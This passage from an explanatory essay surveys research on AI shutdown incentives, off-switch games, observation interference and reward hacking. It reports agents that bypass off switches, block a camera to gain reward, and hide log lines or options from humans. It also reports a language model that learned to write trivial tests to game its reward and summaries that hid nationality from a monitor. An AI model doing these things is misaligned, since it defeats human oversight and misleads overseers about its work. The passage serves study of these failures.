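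The theorems cover finite environments in which the agent sees the whole state and follows an optimal policy. The shutdown result also assumes that the agent maximizes its long-run average reward. If it maximizes only the next reward, later options make no difference, and the off state is as likely as any other to be the best next state. Turner and colleagues expected their main conclusions to extend to hidden state and imperfect policies, and they conjectured that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they did not prove either claim.

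### Objections to counting goals

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that counting reassigned rewards reveals little about any particular agent. An agent that values being off at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut itself down, even though most rearrangements of its values would favour staying on. Similarly, Thorstad argues, when someone helps an old lady across the street, it is not a matter of luck just because they could have committed many crimes instead. Training does not pick goals at random either, as Turner and colleagues partly acknowledge when they note that designers usually try to specify a good reward.

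Thorstad also imagines replacing the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If agents would go there, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If a capable agent would instead treat Dreamland much like being off, then the number of available states doesn't reliably predict its behaviour, which also weakens the original argument about shutdown.

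A third objection is that an agent might find it useful to stay on without being willing to harm people for it. In the same way, money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad cares about other things too and would not rob a bank to get it.

Later work tries to model trained systems more closely. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Turner and Tadepalli extended the result in 2022 to a broad class of decision-makers that can be redirected from one goal to another. In 2023 Krakovna and Kramar argued that an agent that learns a goal compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. But Turner has argued that reward is not what trained policies optimise, and *The Veto Variable* leaves open whether today's most advanced systems represent shutdown as a cost.

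Thorstad's first two objections are strong reasons not to use the theorems as a forecast. They do not affect the calculation with the switch, which starts from a known goal and does not count goals. The third objection applies to it, since the agent might also dislike disabling switches. But a fixed dislike would deter the agent only up to some horizon. At 100 steps, the penalty for disabling the switch would have to exceed 48.5 to deter the agent, and the required penalty keeps growing with the horizon. An agent that never considers disabling the switch would not have this problem.

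### The off-switch game

Another approach is to give the agent an incentive to keep its off switch working. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) note that earlier attempts to adjust an agent's utility function could at best make it indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. They instead consider a robot that tries to maximise the human's utility without knowing exactly what the human wants.

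The robot is considering an action worth $U$ to the human, and only the human knows $U$. The robot can act without asking, which yields $U$, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 4 on average. Waiting is worth 8, because a rational human will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad. The robot therefore waits, although it expects the action to be a good one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, the advantage of waiting over the next best option is

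$$\Delta = \min\{\,E[U \mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\; E[-U \mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\,\}$$

In the example, this is the smaller of 8 and 4. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

The robot has to treat the human's decision as information about $U$. If the switch shut the robot down at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 2, and the robot would do better to act at once.

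The human also has to be reasonably competent. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, waiting is worth $8 - 12e$, so the robot should wait only if $e$ is below one third. The more confident the robot is that the action is good, the fewer mistakes it should tolerate. At 99% confidence, it should wait only if the human errs less than about 2% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not give the toddler an off switch.

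They also analyse a human whose mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of waiting is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human allows an action worth $U$, $\pi'$ is its slope, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the human's choice depends strongly on the action's value. The second term is the expected loss if the human overruled the robot at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later solved the game for any robot belief and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

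A designer can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that a robot that is more uncertain than its evidence justifies produces less value for the human, and that the loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from.

The human's decision is also the robot's only source of information about $U$ in this model. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that if there were other sources, the robot might disable its switch, learn what it could, and then decide for itself. The model also assumes that asking does not lower the payoff. In the first example, the robot would stop asking if each question lowered it by more than 4.

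### When the agent knows something the human does not

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. The human and the agent still want the same outcome, but each sees only part of the state.

In their File Deletion Game, a human wants to delete some files. The human's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. The agent has some code for the job, which is equally likely to be legacy code for version 1.0 or modern code for version 2.0, and only the agent knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

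| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always waits for permission, a human with version 1.0 should refuse, because the average of 3 and −5 is negative. A human with version 2.0 should agree. The average payoff over the four cases is then $(-1+5)/4 = 1$.

Under the best plan, the agent runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The payoff is 3 or −1 with legacy code and 0 or 5 with modern code, for an average of 1.75. The agent bypasses the switch because a human with version 1.0 would otherwise stop legacy code that works. If the agent and the human could share everything they know, they would run the code only when it matched the system, and the average would be 2.

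A human who understands this plan can infer that the code is modern when the agent asks. The result doesn't depend on this inference, because the human makes the same choices without it. Garber and colleagues show more generally that their main findings can still arise when the human ignores what the agent's waiting reveals.

They also prove that if the agent's observations add nothing to what the human already knows about the state, there is an optimal plan in which the agent always waits. If the human's observations add nothing to the agent's, there is one in which it never does. It would be natural to expect that telling the human more always makes the agent wait more, but this is false. In a second version of the game, there are three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code:

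| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the agent should always wait. The human agrees to run the code only with version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. If the human sees the full number, the average rises to 1.17 if the agent still always waits, but the best plan is now to run code A without asking and wait only with code B, which gives an average of 1.33. With the human's extra information, the two can avoid the −5 payoff and run the code in every other case, but only if the agent sometimes acts without asking. Another of Garber and colleagues' examples shows that giving the agent less information can also make it wait less.

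### Limited communication

Letting the agent send messages can have a similar effect. In the next game, the agent makes one of three equally likely observations and the human makes one of four. The payoffs for acting are:

| Human's observation | Agent observes A1 | Agent observes A2 | Agent observes A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| B2 | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| B3 | −10 | −10 | 1.5 |
| B4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

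This is a rescaled version of an example by Garber and colleagues, with one payoff raised from 1 to 1.5. (With the original payoff, a plan in which the agent always waits ties for best when two messages are available, so the example doesn't quite prove their claim.)

Without messages, the agent should always wait. The human agrees only after seeing B4, and the average payoff is 2.5. With two possible messages, under the best plan the agent uses them to tell the human which of A1 and A2 it has seen, and acts without asking after A3. This averages 3.29, slightly more than the 3.25 from the best plan in which it always waits. With three messages, the agent can report exactly what it has seen, so it can go back to always waiting and average 3.46.

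More communication never lowers the best achievable payoff, but limited communication can make the agent defer less often. In this game, two messages are best used for A1 and A2, where mistakes greatly reduce the payoff. A3 is safe enough for the agent to act alone. The games last one round and assume that the human is rational and that asking questions carries no penalty. Garber and colleagues leave open how often situations like these arise in practice.

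### Interfering with what the human sees

An agent can also affect a human's decision by changing what the human observes. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies this in a model where a human and an AI assistant share a reward function that only the human knows at the start. Both may have private information, and their actions can affect the world and each other's observations over many steps.

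In this model, an action *interferes with observations* if another available action would have given the human a more informative observation, with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward. One observation is more informative than another if someone who didn't know the true state could produce the second from the first by deleting parts of it or adding noise. Hiding lines of a log therefore counts as interference if the assistant could have shown the full log without changing the effect on the world or the immediate reward.

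An optimal assistant sometimes gives the human information it could have withheld. In one example, the assistant installs CUDA on a machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, the human should not run it and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on, the human runs the experiment only when it will work and averages 0.5. The optimal assistant therefore reveals its errors, but training on feedback from people with a partial view can reward an agent for hiding them. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere with what the human observes.

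An assistant with private information can sometimes help a human by hiding other information. In one example, the human asks for a list of available CUDA versions and picks one to install. Only the assistant knows which versions are compatible with the rest of the software, and it can affect the choice only by removing versions from the list. Suppose that four are available and one is compatible. The human picks the compatible version a quarter of the time from the full list, and every time if the assistant hides the other three.

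Hiding versions can help without contradicting the basic result in decision theory that free information never hurts a single decision maker, who can always ignore it. The assistant's choice of what to hide is itself informative. If the person knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, they learn from the short list which ones are compatible, which the full list doesn't show. Without knowing why versions are missing, they learn less from the short list than from the full one.

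Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for the assistant's whole policy, taking into account what a human who knows that policy can infer. They prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies without interference in this sense. The proof replaces the assistant's policy with a more informative one and lets the human ignore the extra information, as a single decision maker could. The assistant also doesn't need to hide individual items if it can send the human unlimited free messages, but real messages take time to read, and people may misunderstand them.

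An assistant may have other reasons to interfere if the human does not play optimally. It might change the options the human sees to learn their preferences from their choice, or simplify a decision for someone who makes mistakes. Suppose one of two command-line options is worth 0 and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual gives the exact values, and a short summary shows only which option is better. Under a standard model in which people make more mistakes when the options are closer in value, the human averages 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. With the manual, the human makes more mistakes when the difference is 1, and this outweighs the slightly better choices when it is 7.

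Emmons and colleagues also simulated a human choosing among five products. Each product's value was the sum of two random numbers. The human could see one number for each product, and the assistant could see the other number for some of them. The assistant could hide products before the human chose. When the assistant had no private information, every product it hid lowered the average payoff. Hiding products became more beneficial as the assistant knew more. If the human chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide all but one product.

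### Shared goals and different goals

In these models, the assistant bypasses the switch or filters a list only when doing so gives the human a better result on average, so neither counts as a failure. Garber and colleagues caution that a payoff function may leave out some of what the human cares about, such as keeping control. A more basic problem is that these models assume the agent's goal is right, when people want an off switch largely in case it is wrong.

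Suppose a different agent in the File Deletion Game gets a reward for every program it runs, whether or not the program works. It runs everything without asking, and the human's average payoff is 0.5, compared with 1 from an agent that always waits and 1.75 from the ideal assistant. The ideal assistant also runs legacy code without asking, so a human who saw only that behavior could not tell which of the two agents it was.

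Whether the human should allow such behaviour depends on how confident they are in the agent's goal. If the agent must be either the ideal assistant or the agent that runs everything, the human should let it bypass the switch if they are more than 40% sure that it is the ideal assistant. If a crash costs 50 instead of 5, the ideal assistant still averages 1.75 and always waiting still averages 1, but the other agent now averages −10.75. The human should then insist that the agent always wait unless they are more than 94% sure that it is the ideal assistant. This assumes that the human can enforce the rule.

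Different goals also undermine the result about free information. Emmons and colleagues note that in games with competing interests, giving the players more common knowledge can leave all of them worse off. A human can interpret a filtered list correctly only if they know how the assistant filters it. If the assistant removes versions that compete with a sponsor's product, a human who thinks it is removing incompatible ones will draw the wrong conclusion. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override the interference. With the full list, the human could at least check what the assistant had removed.

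## Experiments in which longer or harder search exploits a flawed reward

The ideal agents in the proofs find the best plan outright. A real planner compares a limited number of plans, using scores that are partly wrong. Its designer can make it search harder by having it compare more plans or favour the top scores more strongly. The designer can also make it search longer by having it count rewards further into the future. Both changes usually help if the scores are accurate, but otherwise they can lead the planner to choose plans that score well only because of an error.

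### Choosing the best of N plans

Suppose a plan's true value and the error in its score are independent draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The score is their sum, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}$. The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the best score among 100 plans averages $2.51 \times \sqrt{2} = 3.55$. Value and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average each makes up half of the winning score. The winning plan is therefore worth 1.77 on average, and the planner overrates it by the same amount, even though the errors average zero across all plans. This effect is called the *optimiser's curse*, and it occurs because picking the top score selects for errors that raise the score as well as for value.

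The curse makes the planner too optimistic, but more search still pays. The best of 10,000 plans scores about 5.45 and is worth 2.72. For true value to fall, the errors have to be of a different kind. Suppose a bug adds 10 to the score of one plan in 1,000, regardless of its value:

| Plans compared | True value of the winner, normal errors | True value of the winner, with the bug |
|---|---|---|
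| 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.61 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 1.06 |

Among 1,000 plans, there is a 63% chance that at least one has the bug, and the search will choose such a plan almost regardless of its value. The small recovery at 10,000 plans comes from choosing among about ten overrated ones. If there were also larger and rarer bugs, the value would fall again once the search was wide enough to find them. An error distribution that keeps producing such larger, rarer errors as the search widens has a *heavy tail*.

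Thomas and Kwa (2023) proved in *When is Goodhart catastrophic* that selecting plans for ever higher scores eventually brings their expected true value back to the average of all plans if the errors in the scores have a heavy tail, sufficiently heavier than that of the true values. If the errors' tail is lighter than an exponential curve, as with normal errors, the expected true value keeps rising.

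Results like these make *Goodhart's law* more precise. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak version, in which pushing the measure further stops helping, from a strong one, in which it does harm. If the measure's errors are normally distributed, its correlation with the goal among the top scorers fades very slowly, but if the errors are sufficiently heavy-tailed, that correlation turns negative. By their rule of thumb for heavy tails, a measure whose correlation with the goal is 0.99 is safe for selecting the top 14% of candidates, but selecting the top 1% requires 0.99995.

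Most of these results assume that error and value are independent, and commenters on Thomas and Kwa's post objected that this is rarely true. For example, smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but not in a world with more replicas of faces than people. In a counterexample from the same discussion, the errors have a standard deviation of 2 for plans within one standard deviation of the average value, and are zero for all others. The top-scoring plans then never average more than 1 in true value, however strict the selection. If the errors were equally large for every plan, that average would grow without limit. Making the scorer perfect for the best plans worsens the selection here because ordinary plans with lucky errors outnumber them among the top scorers. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) likewise finds that the result depends on how error is related to the goal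 as well as on the error's tail, and gives a family of cases in which the goal falls faster when that tail is lighter.

Heavy tails may also be uncommon in practice. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) measured the tails of reward models for language models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors. A more likely cause of harm is that a scorer fitted to one range of plans is used on plans outside it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward signals as highly unreliable once optimisation moves into regions that the training data barely covers. Errors there can favour bad plans. If the plans with the bug were also worth 3 less than the others but kept the same scores, the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans would be worth −0.93, which is worse than a plan picked at random.

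### Blocking the camera

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of a longer horizon in a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The designer wants the agent to push one box into the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box falling in. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box in the hole and −0.01 for each step. Episodes last at most 50 steps. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can get both boxes into the hole.

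Suppose one box takes 6 steps, while blocking the camera and pushing in both takes 20. The honest plan earns 0.94 and the other earns 1.80. The second box is worth 1, so blocking the camera pays whenever it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. With a limit of 50, it always pays if there is time to finish. But the agent will choose it only if the second reward falls within its lookahead horizon. (Unlike the delusion box, this trick tampers with the sensor to earn more of a reward that depends on real boxes.)

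Farquhar and colleagues varied the agent's horizon from 1 step to all 50. At the end of its horizon, the agent also received an approval score for the state it would reach, based on how well a policy that pushes in only one box would do from there. Blocking the camera earned no extra approval, because that policy would still push in only one box. When the approval scores were accurate, an agent with a horizon of one step did what the designer wanted. As the horizon grew, the agent first blocked the camera from starting positions where this took few steps, then from all of them.

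With random noise added to the approval scores, agents with short horizons failed at the task, those with medium horizons pushed in one box, and those with long horizons blocked the camera. David Lindner, one of the researchers, told the podcast AXRP (2025) that a typical safe range might be 5 to 15 steps. More noise raises the lower end of this range, because the agent has to look further ahead to make up for inaccurate scores, but blocking the camera still takes the same number of steps. In a version where the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera, it could have a longer horizon without misbehaving.

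Farquhar and colleagues computed these policies by *value iteration*, which starts with the rewards available in one step and works backwards, adding one step of lookahead at each pass. This produces a table of actions, so the lookahead happened while the table was being computed, as with the lookup table at the blind corner.

A longer horizon doesn't always lead to more exploitation of the reward, because looking further ahead can lower the reward an agent gets. Farquhar and colleagues also give an example in which an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take a path worth 91, while one that looks two steps ahead takes a path worth −91. Only an agent that looks ahead to the end is sure to get the highest stated reward, and even that doesn't guarantee what the designer wants.

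### Hacks that take one step and hacks that take several

Farquhar and colleagues divide reward hacking into two kinds. In *single-step reward hacking*, one undesired action gets a high reward. In *multi-step reward hacking*, an undesired strategy gets a high total reward, and at least two of its steps are necessary but not sufficient on their own. Blocking the camera is part of a multi-step hack because it earns nothing until the agent pushes in the boxes.

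One experiment produced a multi-step hack in the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program. A second copy of the model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. The program's reward was the share of those ten tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length.

After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning had learned to write one trivial test ten times. Asked for a program to sort a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already sorted, and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Its reward was high, but it did badly on tests it had not written. The tests it wrote were correct, so a rater who checked each one for mistakes would have found none.

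The experiment shows that training can produce this strategy, but not how often it would in ordinary development. Farquhar and colleagues told the model to act as a bad programmer, so that it had something to learn. In a follow-up post, *MONA three month later*, the researchers say the model rarely tried any hack in early versions of the experiment, so ordinary training produced a well-behaved model.

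### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

The remedy that Farquhar and colleagues propose is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. Training makes the agent choose, in each state $s$, the action $a$ that maximises

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what follows. Rewards from later steps do not count. The agent can still carry out a long plan if the overseer recognizes why each step is useful, but training gives it no reason to prepare a trick that only raises reward in later steps.

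In the programming experiment, both methods used the same rewards, and the only difference was that under MONA the reward for the program did not affect how the model learned to write tests. The MONA model got a lower reward during training but did better on the separate tests, and for the sorting problem it wrote a program that sorts. It had tried weak tests during training, but they earned no extra reward at the step where it wrote them. In the grid experiment, MONA also removed the camera trick from an agent that started out using it every time, so MONA does more than keep agents from discovering hacks.

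MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah (2025) report in *MONA managed myopia with approval feedback* that in some runs of the programming experiment, the model wrote a program that listed the expected answer to each test. The penalty for long programs outweighed any gain from this, but another task might have no such penalty. They argue that single actions are easier to evaluate and usually do less damage, if the designer keeps the steps small.

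Single-step hacks can still greatly reduce quality. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained a chatbot on scores for single replies. The scores kept rising, while quality on a separate evaluation improved at first and then declined. Training on whole conversations produced the same pattern and some of the same tricks, such as asking several questions in one reply. The short horizon didn't prevent reward hacking in this case because a single reply could exploit the reward model.

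MONA may also make an agent less capable. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played and which surprised top players but proved brilliant. An overseer who didn't expect the move to work would not have approved it. AXRP host Daniel Filan doubted this example, since AlphaGo's opponent and the commentators took the move seriously as soon as they saw it. A MONA agent can outperform its overseer, because recognising a good move is easier than finding one. If the approval scores accurately reflect how well some expert would do from each state, the agent performs at least as well as that expert.

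### When approval depends on outcomes

The overseer also has to base approval on their own judgement of the plan, not on its results. Farquhar and colleagues showed this with a model that first summarised a loan application and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. They constructed the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the correct decision and their finances predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, with more doubtful wording for English applicants than for Welsh ones. MONA prevented this, and the model did about as well as it could without using nationality.

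They then based the approval on results by giving each summary to a separate, fixed copy of the model and rewarding the summary if that copy decided correctly. The hidden signals came back, even though the optimisation was still short-sighted. A summary that hinted at nationality now earned an immediate reward because the other copy responded to the summary's tone.

An overseer who only imagines the outcome can make a similar mistake. On AXRP, Filan described an objection by Richard Ngo, in which an AI system is writing a book and the overseer approves the first paragraph because they foresee that the book will sell well, but don't notice that it will be propaganda. Filan concluded that the method is safe unless the overseer foresees the high reward without understanding how it will come about. Lindner agreed, but thought this was unlikely with ordinary human judgement and more likely if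 the overseer relied on something like a prediction market.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested approval from a trained model. In the released data from the original neural-network runs in the camera grid, agents blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases under ordinary training and in none under MONA with ideal approval. Heath replaced the ideal approval with small classifiers trained to recognise intended and hacked behaviour. The best agent never blocked the camera, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under ideal approval. Heath acknowledges that this is weak evidence of safety, because an agent this incapable has few chances to cheat. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, while the original runs had about a million.

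### A planner that searches harder

While the camera experiments varied how far ahead the agent looked, Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, varied how strongly a simulated robot's planner favoured the plans with the best scores. The scores came from a small neural network trained on comparisons between pairs of recorded movements. The planner used the true simulator to predict the results of its actions, so Bakshi and Bose could separate errors in the scorer from errors in predicted dynamics.

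The planner starts from a *cloned policy*, which imitates recorded behaviour. At each step it takes the 20-step plan that this policy would follow, makes 256 noisy copies, and scores them. It then averages the copies, giving a copy with score $\hat{J}$ a weight proportional to $e^{\hat{J}/\lambda}$, carries out the first action of the averaged plan, and plans again. The temperature $\lambda$ sets how hard it searches. At $\lambda = 3$, which Bakshi and Bose call gentle search, a plan that scores one point more than another gets 1.4 times the weight. At $\lambda = 0.01$, which is hard search, the top plan gets practically all the weight.

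Two of the tasks were to make simulated bodies, called HalfCheetah and Hopper, run or hop forwards. For each, the scorer learned from 2,000 comparisons by crowd workers, who agreed with the true ranking on 73% and 64% of pairs. In other tasks a robot arm opened a drawer, slid a plate or opened a window. Most labels for the arm came from a program that made deliberate mistakes and agreed with the true ranking on 86 to 88% of pairs. Bakshi and Bose also labelled some drawer and plate pairs themselves, without knowing which clip was better. The table shows average true returns, with a perfect scorer, which uses the true reward, for comparison:

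| Task and labels | Cloned policy alone | Learned scorer, gentle search | Learned scorer, hard search | Perfect scorer, hard search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 2,000 crowd | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, 2,000 crowd | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 synthetic | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 human | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Plate, 500 synthetic | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

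In every row, hard search with the learned scorer did worse than both gentle search and the cloned policy without planning. With the human labels, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs. The results with the perfect scorer show that search itself was usually not the cause. Hopper was the exception. Hard search lowered its return from 575 to 396 even with the true reward, because the body often fell over beyond the planner's 20-step horizon.

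Hard search didn't always lower the return. On the window-opening task, it raised the return from 295 to between 375 and 392, regardless of how many labels the scorer had. On the button-pressing task, it made no clear difference. With 2,000 synthetic labels instead of 500, hard search no longer lowered the return on the drawer task, where it reached 948, compared with 899 under gentle search. On the plate task, it still lowered the return from 977 to 319. Human labels weren't always worse than synthetic ones. When the same 300 plate pairs were labeled both ways, hard search reached 1,066 with the human labels and 499 with the synthetic ones.

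### Why an accurate scorer gave bad advice

The drawer scorer trained on 500 synthetic labels correctly ordered 88% of the pairs held out from training. But when Bakshi and Bose compared its scores for the planner's 256 proposals with the true returns, the correlation was only 0.07. If scores and returns follow a joint normal distribution, ordering 88% of pairs correctly corresponds to a correlation of 0.93, and a correlation of 0.07 corresponds to ordering 52% correctly, barely better than chance.

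The two figures differ because the held-out pairs were easier to rank than the planner's proposals. The held-out pairs came from the same recordings as the training pairs, which ranged from clean runs of the cloned policy to very noisy ones, so many pairs had an obvious winner. The planner's proposals all start from the same state and vary a single plan, so the differences between them are small. The noise in these proposals also produces movements that the recordings do not cover. In some runs, the arm moved into a corner of the workspace that the scorer rated highly, although it never appears in the recordings.

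The scorer trained on human labels had the highest held-out accuracy, 97%, but gave the worst results on the drawer. The labeller had marked 55 of the 300 pairs "can't tell". When Bakshi and Bose instead ordered all 300 pairs by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. Dropping 55 pairs at random gave the same result, but when they dropped the 55 that the labeller could not decide, the drawer never opened. The planner needed the information in these close comparisons, and held-out accuracy did not reflect this because it was highest where the comparisons were easy.

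Held-out tests can also understate how well a scorer works on a planner's proposals. The Hopper scorer had a correlation of only 0.08 with the true reward at individual steps of the recorded data, but 0.66 with the true returns of the planner's proposals.

Bakshi and Bose prove a limit on how far the planner's predicted gain can be wrong. Let $\sigma_e$ be the standard deviation of the scorer's error across the $N$ proposals. If the planner divides its weight equally among $k$ of them, then

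$$|\text{true gain} - \text{predicted gain}| \le \sigma_e\sqrt{N/k - 1}$$

The square root is 1 when the search keeps the top half of 256 plans and about 16 when it keeps only the best one. The same errors can therefore do much more damage when the search is harder. An error that affects all the plans equally does no damage, because it doesn't change which plans are chosen.

The scorer failed in two ways. With synthetic drawer labels, its estimate of what the robot did rose as the true return fell, which suggests that the robot was reaching states the scorer overrated. On the plate, and with human labels, the estimate fell along with the true return. Bakshi and Bose interpret this second pattern as the optimiser's curse repeating at every step, where the planner keeps choosing plans that look good by luck and replacing them before finishing. They present both explanations as interpretations,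 not proven mechanisms.

### Limiting the search and labelling its plans

The safest remedy they tested limits the search according to how often the scorer correctly ranks pairs of the planner's own proposals. They measured this on 100 pairs, using true return as the correct ranking. On the drawer and plate with synthetic labels, the robot then succeeded in every run and kept 86 to 94% of the cloned policy's return. With the human drawer labels, the rule turned the search off. The rule was too cautious on the window, where searching helps.

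A deployed robot would need a person to rank those pairs, and that person may make the same mistakes as the scorer. When the author whose labels trained the scorer also ranked the 100 pairs, the rule relied too heavily on the scorer and the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs, compared with all 10 when the other author ranked the pairs.

Labelling movements that the planner itself produced helped more. Bakshi and Bose used half of a fixed total of 500 drawer labels on movements the planner had produced with an earlier scorer, and hard search then averaged 834 instead of 504. When they also penalised plans on which five separately trained scorers disagreed, the average rose to 975, above the cloned policy's 898.

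A simpler method, which scores several noisy versions of the next action and carries out the highest-scoring one, had the same weakness. With a scorer trained on 500 pairs, choosing from 16 versions did worse than taking a single noisy action, on both the drawer and the plate. With a scorer trained on 2,000 pairs, choosing did better for every number of versions tested.

All of these experiments used simulations, small networks, two human labellers and usually 10 runs per result. The effect also appeared when the planner predicted movements with a learned model instead of a perfect simulator. Harder search then lowered the drawer return from 842 to 650 with the learned scorer, while the return with the perfect scorer reached 1,013.

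## Experiments in which planners rely on wrong models

An agent with the right goal can still choose badly if it is wrong about the present state or about what its actions will do. At the blind corner, if a pillar caused both clear readings, the probability that a person is there is still 2.7% and going is still worth −1.73. The robot treats the readings as independent, so it calculates a probability of 0.31% and a value of 0.69 for going.

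The same mistake makes the robot overvalue its plan before it takes any reading. It values "look twice, and go if both readings are clear" at 0.45, but if the second reading always repeats the first, that plan averages −1.28, the same as a reflex robot gets by going after one clear reading. More readings don't help. After a third clear reading the robot computes 0.97, but going is still worth −1.73.

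To fix this, the designer has to include the pillar among the possible hidden states. Suppose the robot assigns probability $c$ to every later reading repeating the first. After two clear readings, going is better than waiting only if $c$ is below about 26%. A long run of clear readings also suggests that the readings are repeating, because a working sensor gives a false alarm one time in ten. With $c$ at 10%, the risk is lowest after three clear readings, at 0.36%. After 17 clear readings in a row, the risk would be back above 1%, and the robot should wait.

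### A state that serves the reward but not safety

The corner robot's state represents the person but assigns the wrong probability, whereas a learned state may not represent the person at all. Many world models compress the history of observations into a list of numbers, and training determines what information is kept. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish a state that is sufficient for the task from one that is sufficient for safety. Two histories can lead to the same predicted reward but require different actions to avoid harm.

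Suppose a delivery robot's reward depends only on how fast it delivers, and its camera has just recorded someone stepping behind a pillar. The sighting doesn't change the predicted delivery time, so training doesn't encourage the network to retain it. Adding a penalty for collisions would, but perhaps only weakly. If a person is there on one trip in 10,000 and the penalty is 100, forgetting them lowers the reward by an average of 0.01 per trip. A network with limited capacity may gain more by predicting something common.

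Wang and colleagues describe work in which predictable but irrelevant backgrounds took up capacity in visual world models or disrupted their performance. They warn against discarding whatever is irrelevant to the reward, since it may still matter for safety. A model's state can also be out of date, for example if it still places a person where the robot last saw them.

The table shows how forgetting the person affects the robot's action. The assumptions are that a person who stepped behind the pillar has an even chance of being in the way, that a collision is worth −100 and a fast delivery 1, and that slowing down avoids any collision and is worth 0.8.

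| Stage | Robot that forgets | Robot that remembers |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | a person steps behind the pillar | a person steps behind the pillar |
| State (chance of a person in the way) | 0.1% | 50% |
| Predicted value of full speed | 0.90 | −49.5 |
| Predicted value of slowing down | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Action | full speed | slow down |

The forgetful robot's camera works, and its prediction is reasonable given the state it starts from. Wang and colleagues assign a failure to the earliest stage at which something relevant to safety goes wrong, which here is the state. A collision alone would not reveal this, since a late sensor reading, a bad prediction or slow brakes could also cause one. If the person happens to stay out of the way, the robot's log records a fast, successful trip, which later training may reinforce.

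Many errors in the state do no harm. If the true risk were 0.15% instead of 0.1%, full speed would be worth 0.85 and still be the better choice. Wang and colleagues call an error *decision-critical* if it changes something that matters to the choice of plan, such as which plans are feasible or how they rank. The evidence that lossy states cause such errors is incomplete. Studies in the survey show that agents behave worse in test environments when their state lacks information, but the studies do not trace actual harm to a stale memory in a deployed system.

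### When a wrong model reverses a ranking

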